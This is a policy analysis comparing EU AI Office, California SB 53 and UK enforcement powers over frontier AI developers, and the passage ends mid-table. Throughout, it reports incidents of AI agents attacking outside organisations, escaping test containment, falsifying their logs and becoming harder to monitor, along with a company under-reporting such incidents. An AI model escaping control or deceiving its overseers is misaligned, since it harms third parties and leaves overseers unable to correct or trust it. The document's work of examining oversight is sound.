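Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore in theory be fined 30 percent of its turnover, though the fine must be proportionate. Lawfare puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

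The same maximum fine applies whether a provider breaches the Act's duties, fails to answer an information request properly, refuses access for an evaluation or does not carry out a required measure. Lawfare gives a lower limit of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but the official text contains no such tier. So on paper, a company cannot reduce its maximum fine by withholding evidence of a breach.

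Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can then see the documents they are based on and reply in up to 50 pages. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

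The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. Each formal step, including an information request, restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. Because the AI Office has already sent requests, it should have plenty of time.

A harder problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' attacks on outside organisations in July, before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026. The procedural regulation does not specify how to treat conduct before that date, so the companies could argue that the Commission cannot punish it, even though the duties already applied. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued after that date, such as the use of an inadequate risk assessment.

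### Staff, money and expertise

The AI Office has grown steadily. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff in December 2024, only around 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act. He wanted more than 200. A later European Commission page listed more than 125. The latest figures come from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. She put the total at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, and said that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

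The AI Office may get more staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission advertised about 40 new contract posts in two of the office's units as enforcement began. But the office has struggled to recruit before, so some of these posts may go unfilled.

If the AI safety unit supervised ten developers, it would have about four people for each. Those four would have to read the developer's safety framework and model reports, follow up on incidents, consider any claim that a model poses no systemic risk, and prepare evaluations. Four people might be enough to question a developer about its documents, but they would have little time to check the answers independently.

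Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. That is more than the whole AI Office employs now, including staff who promote AI innovation and support national authorities. Lawfare, which cites the recommendation, does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at the number, so it is better evidence that the office is too small than of how large it should be. Comparing the number with the 40 people in the safety unit is also only approximate, because other units may supervise matters such as copyright.

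The AI Office also has a tight budget. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts it at €46.5 million, while Britain's AISI began with £100 million. These figures are from 2025, and the office's budget has to cover far more than testing models. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI that year.

The office can supplement its staff with outside evaluators. The Commission may appoint them through an open call, a standing list or ordinary procurement, or choose them directly from the Scientific Panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI model providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it may rule out some of the best candidates, since people often learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them. The pool of qualified evaluators is already thin, according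 to Lawfare.

The office's scientific advice is stronger. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the panel of 60 experts had recently held its first meeting. It also named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on AI safety and verification, as the office's lead scientific adviser. He will support its testing and evaluation of models. Advisers can improve the design of a test, but the office still needs people to run it and deal with the company afterwards.

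The European Commission maintains that the AI Office is ready, stating in an official answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, that it has established "the structures and competencies needed for using enforcement powers". The record supports this claim for information requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote after the first requests that the office had "done its homework". The claim remains unproven for evaluations, which need more people and equipment.

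### The requests since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she confirmed to Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes what the Commission wanted to know:

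- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These questions cover matters that the companies otherwise check themselves. For example, an answer about how much access evaluators had could show whether an outside test was thorough enough to deserve much weight.

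The Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider because, Virkkunen explained, it had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. This gives companies a reason to cooperate early, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a company that received no formal request has satisfied the office or is still negotiating with it.

The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A missing summary is easy to identify, so a small team can pursue dozens of companies at once. Safety cases take much more work per company.

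If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. Article 101 does not mention a second request, so the Commission may have chosen to add this step.

In September the Commission's public statements became tougher. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told AI companies to "get their house in order". Regnier added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

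In October, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about several cyberattacks by AI systems that summer, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (9 October 2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, states that the AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies supplied voluntarily and found them insufficient.

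According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission further asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This matters beyond the incidents because a company's safeguards may depend on monitoring that works less well with each new model.

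On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission finds the companies' answers insufficient, it will also have grounds to evaluate their models.

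### Is this slow?

The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces itself against the largest companies. Its duties for those companies took effect in August 2023. According to Lawfare, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

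If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have done so four to five months after its powers began. That is broadly the same pace as under the Digital Services Act, but with a smaller team. The staff who enforced that act also had years of experience with competition cases. The AI Office had the advantage of having spent a year talking to providers before its powers began.

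Once opened, an AI case may take longer than the case against X. Part of that case concerned deceptive interface design, which officials could see by using the site. A laboratory's risk assessment and test records are inside the company, and an investigator has to know what to ask for. The lack of a fine by December is therefore weak evidence of whether the office is willing to impose one. A better sign will be whether it evaluates a model when a company's documents leave an important question unanswered.

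### Relying on what companies declare

The Act's strictest duties rely heavily on what providers report about themselves. A provider estimates its own training compute, assesses its own risks and decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain criticised this reliance in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported the letter. According to Uuk's summary, the three organisations asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary.

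The criticism that the AI Office lacks capacity is stronger than the criticism that it lacks legal powers. The Office already has the right to obtain compute logs, rerun a company's tests and inspect the servers on which a model runs. Compute estimates are fairly easy to check with those logs. Repeating a test for cyberattack skills takes specialists, secure computers and suitable access to the model, and the result may be out of date when the next version appears. Both the letter and the estimate of 160 staff come from Pour Demain, so they are not independent evidence of a shortage.

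The threat of a fine for misleading answers should discourage outright lies, but only if somebody can discover them. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers to report possible violations. A separate channel takes reports from companies that build products on the models. These reports could be particularly useful to a small office because they can point it to the right document. But they depend on someone being willing to come forward, and they cannot replace routine checks.

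The Commission calls its informal technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and planned to intensify them after August. It reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

Starting this way makes sense for several reasons. No court has yet interpreted most of the duties. A company may be able to strengthen a safeguard within weeks, whereas a fine requires a full procedure and the company can challenge it before the Court of Justice. The AI Office may also learn more from a conversation between engineers than from a written answer that lawyers have checked line by line.

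However, outsiders cannot see what the dialogues achieve. Lawfare warned in May that if structured dialogues produced only vague assurances, providers would conclude that the office wanted to avoid confrontation. The October requests suggest that the office will escalate when the information companies volunteer is inadequate, but they came more than two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the attacks. Dialogue is a reasonable way to improve a company's risk assessment, but it is too slow as a first step when a model has already attacked someone else's systems.

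### More products to supervise, and older models still to come

The AI Omnibus, July's amending law, gave the AI Office more to do. Lawfare explained in May that the proposal would make the office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems that form part of very large online platforms. The office would therefore supervise a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority would normally supervise a bank's chatbot built on the same model.

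In July, the European Commission confirmed that this division of work applies to the Act's bans on harmful practices and its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI. Cases under these rules are of a different kind and often concern consumer products. The Omnibus also added bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material.

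The Commission anticipated at least some of this work. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. Those posts were for the additional duties, so they would not necessarily make it easier to supervise frontier models. Postponing the high-risk rules gives the office some relief, but only until December 2027.

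Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 add to the backlog. Their providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini, which advises companies to document which models qualify. The models in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases are too recent to qualify. But a provider's later versions of a model count as the same model, so a company might claim the later deadline for an update to an old one. The AI Office would then have to decide when an update becomes a new model. The remaining older models will come under its supervision when the extra time ends, four months before the first high-risk rules apply.

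## Can California's agencies enforce SB 53?

California's Attorney General can sue a company for breaking SB 53. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the penalties he sought come from a much older consumer protection law. SB 53 provides a reporting channel, a modest fine and a yearly review of its definitions. It gives no agency the power to inspect a laboratory, test a model or stop a release.

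### Who does what

| Agency | Role under SB 53 | What SB 53 does not let it do |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk; publishes a yearly summary | Fine a company, inspect it or test its models |
| Attorney General | Sues for penalties; receives disclosures from protected employees | Test a model or block its release |
| Department of Technology | Recommends changes to the definitions each year | Change the definitions |

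Cal OES runs two reporting channels, as the law firm MoFo (2025) explains. One takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers or the public. The other takes large developers' confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. Cal OES must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

The statute lets Cal OES pass incident reports to other state agencies but doesn't require it to. Cal OES cannot sue, and the Attorney General, who can, may not see the reports. The two offices could fix this by agreeing to share every report.

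The Department of Technology oversees the state government's own computer projects. Its only job under SB 53 is to advise on who the law should cover.

### A fine of up to $1 million

SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to a *large* frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

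Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. A start-up with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million could conceal an incident without risking a fine under SB 53, and the Attorney General would need another law to punish it.

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is about 26 minutes' worth. Under the AI Act, the maximum fines for these two companies would be roughly €15 million and $600 million.

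A fine of this size is unlikely to change a large company's decision about when to release a model, though fines for several violations could add up to more. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity and forces the company to hand over internal documents. For the biggest developers, those consequences probably matter more than the money.

### The missing powers and the substitutes

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to visit a developer's offices, require answers to follow-up questions or obtain a model for testing. No agency can make binding rules under the law, except that Cal OES has a narrow power to accept a federal reporting standard. No official approves a model before its release. The law's enforcement clause provides only for fines, so it offers no way to have a dangerous model withdrawn. The EU's AI Office has nearly all of these powers, at least in law.

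The main objection of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, to copying the law nationally was about verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The public record of 2026 largely fits that prediction. The main leads came from Hugging Face's and OpenAI's own announcements and from the Midas Project's complaints.

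The Attorney General has investigative powers outside SB 53. California's Government Code lets the head of a state department subpoena documents and testimony while investigating a matter within the department's remit. The department head can issue the subpoena before any lawsuit, and a court can enforce it if the company refuses. Once a case begins, the state can also question the company's staff under oath.

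The Unfair Competition Law fills some of the other gaps. It prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and courts can order companies to stop them. "Unlawful" includes breaches of other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim. To bring a case about unfair or misleading conduct, the state does not have to prove that a model's training took more than 10^26 operations or that an event was a critical safety incident.

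These powers work best after something has gone wrong. A subpoena can obtain test results that a company already has, but it is a poor way for the state to run its own tests. A judge might order access to a model during a lawsuit, though probably not in time to affect its release. The Attorney General also needs a reason to investigate, and SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections that would supply one.

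### Staff, expertise and the first reports

Cal OES hosts the reporting portal on the page of its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the unit that helps public bodies in the state defend their networks. Developers can use the portal to send incident reports and internal-use summaries.

A cybersecurity centre is a sensible place to send reports of stolen model weights or hacking by AI agents. In August 2026 the Governor of California (2026) announced a new programme, and Cal OES is taking part in it, to help state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure detect and respond to cyberattacks. But cybersecurity experience is less useful for judging whether a model deceived its developer, or how much it could help someone build a biological weapon.

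Cal OES has hired someone who helped write the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53. The agency reached a view on the Hugging Face case within three weeks of OpenAI's announcement, so somebody there is applying the law's definitions. Its staffing and budget for this work are not public.

There is also no public count of the reports received. SB 53 exempts them from California's Public Records Act, which normally lets people request government documents. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to share details of a security flaw, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the state receives many reports or none.

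Starting in 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The statute, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to send the report to the legislature and the governor, and to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

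There are so few frontier developers that these limits could leave very little to publish. Even saying that one company lost control of a coding model might identify the company. The first report may also omit the Hugging Face attack, the best-known incident of 2026, because Cal OES decided that developers did not have to report it. A low total would therefore be poor evidence that few incidents had occurred. It would help if Cal OES also said how many reports it had rejected as outside the definition, and why.

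The Attorney General's office has shown more capacity. The OpenAI complaint lists eight state lawyers besides the Attorney General, Rob Bonta. At a conference on 30 September, Bonta called the work "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). Eight lawyers is a substantial team for one case, but they also need engineers who can read agent logs. The office can hire expert witnesses for a trial, which is easier than keeping enough specialists on staff to monitor every developer.

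The Department of Technology's capacity is the hardest to judge because the department has not yet published any recommendations under SB 53. A few people could do its work if they understand how developers count training compute.

### What the Carnegie report recommends

The November 2026 report by Singer and colleagues is a guide to putting SB 53 into effect. It starts from the dilemma that early rules may lock in bad policy because AI changes so quickly, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws.

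Singer and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify". Frontier companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their practices work.

SB 53 specifies what companies must disclose but gives agencies no power to test a disclosure they doubt. Singer and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by recommending that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to examine AI models.

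They argue that California will shape how it manages AI risk for years through its early decisions on which companies the policy covers, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials triage incident information. The state is in a very different position on each.

The Department of Technology's first recommendations could prompt the legislature to act on coverage, and the department can draw on the Carnegie report when writing them.

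No agency can make binding rules on how detailed the frameworks must be. The Attorney General could publish guidance on what he considers an adequate framework, or sue a company whose framework is too vague. Guidance would be quicker, but a company could ignore it until a court agreed with him.

Cal OES can decide on its own how to triage incidents. It could, for example, call a developer the same day about agents that had falsified their logs, and leave a complaint about a rude chatbot for later. It could also ask developers for more than the short description the law requires. They could refuse, but that might give the Attorney General a reason to investigate.

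The report also recommends that California prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research completely and may improve very quickly as a result. This would happen inside the companies, and SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk could arrive too late if models were improving from week to week.

Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the final chapter. That seems fair for a law meant mainly to gather evidence. So far, though, much of the evidence the public has seen came from companies' voluntary disclosures and the Attorney General's investigation, neither of which depended on SB 53's reporting channel.

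### Whistleblowers

Without inspections, an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a company skipped a step in its framework. A tip can identify the relevant document or test results, which the Attorney General can then subpoena.

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from punishing a covered employee for certain disclosures, or from using a contract to prevent them. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. According to MoFo, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

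Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. All frontier developers must give covered staff clear notice of their rights. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the employee reports his office has reviewed.

The main criticism of the whistleblower rules is that they protect too few people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. As enacted, the rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers may be the first to notice AI agents using the internet without permission, but would probably not qualify.

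California's general whistleblower law reduces this problem by protecting any employee who tells a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The server engineer could therefore safely report that the company had broken SB 53.

The gap is widest for conduct that is dangerous but legal. Suppose a member of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May had wanted to warn the state. The general whistleblower law would have protected them only if they reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law. SB 53 would have protected them only if they worked on safety risks and could reasonably connect what they saw to a danger of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, an argument few people would risk their job on.

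A simple remedy would be to protect any worker, including a contractor, who tells the state about a loss of control over an AI model. This would cost the state little, though Cal OES and the Attorney General would have to sort through more tips.

### The case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an investigation into incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. It adds that the office is monitoring the industry's compliance with "California laws", a phrase broad enough to include SB 53. The subpoena sought more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's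 *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

The state sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two laws on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments.

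A subpoena can help the state learn of incidents that a company has not disclosed. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report these incidents only if they met the law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

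The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have also counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. If a million Californians had received one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

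OpenAI has rejected the state's approach. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that the company pointed to its technical and independent reports on the incident and its stronger safeguards. Anthropic's incidents show that the problem is shared, which is a reason to look at other companies too, but this does not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

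The claim that OpenAI misled the public looks easier to prove than the public nuisance claim, because a court can compare the company's promises with its internal records. A public nuisance must interfere with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people, and the attack mainly affected one company. To argue that the threat is wider, the state warns in its complaint that agents could interfere with power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). A judge may hesitate to call a risk of future attacks a nuisance when the company says it has already tightened its controls.

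Private groups have tried the same route. Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies. They could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, but the Unfair Competition Law lets them ask a court to change the companies' conduct. To do so, they have to show that they lost money or property, which the companies will probably dispute.

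California took a frontier developer to court before the EU had opened a formal case, even though the AI Office has far more specialised powers. An experienced office can evidently move quickly under a general law. But the lawsuit does not test the Attorney General's power to seek penalties under SB 53, which remains in force. If the state wins, the judgment may do more to clarify the law on misleading the public than to establish how carefully a company must test a frontier model.

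### Newsom's order and what it revives

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described it as reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, including the "kill switch". The order asks the Government Operations Agency for recommendations on changing the law and places no duties on companies, so the headline overstates it.

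The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI regulation, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The Governor of California announced the results on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Question in the September order | November recommendation |
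|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut down its models | A "kill switch", with continuing outside verification | Verified containment protocols, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit | Verifiers based inside laboratories; independent checks of safety documents | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
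| Incident reports | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm | A range of loss-of-control incidents | Wider reporting |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care | None | Baseline standards set by the state for all AI companies |
| Recursive self-improvement | No specific rule | None | A power to cap its development and use |

Of the recommendations that go beyond SB 1047, the state's power to order a shutdown is the hardest to put into practice. An official would have to judge within hours whether a model is dangerous enough to switch off, and what else would stop working if it were. California has no technical team to do this today. The state would need to create one, or have a standing arrangement with outside experts, before the power would be much use.

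The order also sets deadlines for two laws that Newsom signed earlier in September. SB 813 creates a system for designating independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety. The Government Operations Agency must publish the application criteria by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 creates the register of AI auditors, and the agency must finish the first stage of work on it by 1 December 2027 under the order. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 does not make audits compulsory either, and that auditors do not have to register until 2029.

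These dates make mandatory verification difficult before the second half of 2027, even if the legislature acts at once. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But an ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028. An urgent bill could apply sooner but would need a two-thirds majority. Until a new law takes effect, the agencies have to work with SB 53 and the state's general laws.

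### Would the Board of Frontier Models have done better?

SB 1047's final text placed the Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency and gave it nine members. The governor would have appointed five, subject to state Senate confirmation: one member of the open-source community, one member of the AI industry, and one expert each in AI safety, critical infrastructure cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the other four.

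This range of expertise matches the harms in the California laws much better than Cal OES's background in emergencies and cybersecurity. The agency would also have needed the board's approval for thresholds, audit rules, and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. SB 53, by contrast, gives no expert body the power to turn what the state learns into binding rules.

But the board would not have been an enforcement agency. SB 1047 gave it no inspectors or laboratory for testing models, and the Attorney General would still have brought the cases. An earlier version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division, a permanent office that could charge developers fees to cover its costs. Legislators removed the division in August 2024 and kept the board. The division would have been closer to what California lacks now, if it could have recruited technical staff in competition with the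 companies it oversaw.

SB 1047's board would probably have left California better equipped to set rules, but only slightly better equipped to investigate. Other parts of the bill had larger advantages. Developers would have sent incident reports directly to the Attorney General, who could also have obtained the full version of each yearly audit. The lawyers who decide whether to sue would have regularly received information from inside the companies. Under SB 53, they have to find that information through tips, news reports and subpoenas.

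## What could the UK enforce today, and what has been proposed?

The UK has no law that requires a frontier developer to hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. It does have a technical team that can test models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which California lacks despite having a frontier AI law. Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in autumn 2026. The government wants an international agreement first, and its business secretary argued in December that Britain could lose access to models made abroad if it made testing compulsory.

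### The law as it stands

Most British laws that could apply to AI take effect when somebody uses a system, so they make users responsible rather than designers. A hospital that sorts patients with AI, for example, has duties under equality, data protection and medical law, while the company that trained the underlying model has far fewer. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), regulators have no power to test an AI system before its release, or to block one that poses unacceptable risks. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks.

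Suppose that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into a British company instead of Hugging Face. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, but a prosecutor has to prove that a person intended it, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Data protection law would have required the victim to report a breach that put people's personal data at risk, normally within 72 hours. OpenAI would have had no specific duty to tell a British authority that its agents had escaped or to explain why its controls had failed.

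After the summer's incidents, the government announced an "agentic AI incident response capability". Rough reports that Computer Weekly likened it to first responders for cyberattacks. Such a team can respond only to incidents it learns about, and no law requires developers to notify it.

British law has no definition of a frontier model, no threshold, no regulator for developers and no audit procedure. The closest provision is ministers' unused power to make regulations on AI safety under the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

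### AISI's money, people and record

AISI receives £80 million a year. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), gave that figure in a December speech and compared it with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide, as reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The EU AI Office's total 2025 budget of €46.5 million is a more informative comparison, because a testing body does not have to match what companies spend on chips and data centres.

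The latest Budget provides another £500 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office, but this money also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

AISI pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge that it has been effective at bringing leading technical people into government. They say its tests of unreleased models have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its open-source testing software, Inspect, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

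The AI Security Institute recently compared the hacking skills of closed models, which run on their developers' servers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a British regulator kept a dangerous closed model off the market, a developer outside the country's reach might therefore release a downloadable model with similar skills within half a year. That delay would still give hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems.

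AISI is a directorate of the government's science department and has no legal powers of its own. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action from a company that disagrees with AISI about a model's safety.

Unlike the EU's AI Office, AISI cannot order a company to improve weak security against model theft. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the leading companies could not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models.

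### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026 AISI learned that a foreign government could interrupt its access to new models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, which it had made available only to certain American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

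An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model" because the developers were American companies. By that account, the White House wanted to delay Britain's access rather than deny it permanently.

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover the three models launched that week. AISI could presumably still test the versions that customers used, but it would have lost the chance to find flaws in time for the developers to fix them before release. The loss was greater for Mythos 5.1, because AISI had no public version to test instead.

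The White House reversed its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which summarises a Telegraph report of 11 October. AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softening of the American attitude to international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the first report and the restoration of access, and conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

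A British law probably would not have prevented the interruption. A legal duty to share its models would have given a company a good reason to decline the White House's request, but the US can do more than make requests. Bloomberg reported that the US had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, and a British statute could not have overridden that. A law that applied only to models on the British market would also not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain.

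### Two sets of recommendations and two bills

The committees' proposals are recommendations without draft clauses. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has full legal text and the government's support, but it mainly protects essential services from attack. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of the House of Lords, reintroduced a fourth proposal, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in March 2025. It was a private member's bill, which a backbencher proposes without the government. Such bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the parliamentary session, and that session has ended.

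| Proposal | Status | Definitions | Threshold | Enforcement body | Audit procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Recommendations | Harms and acceptable risks, for the government to define | For the government to set | New powers over access and release | Independent verification of safety claims |
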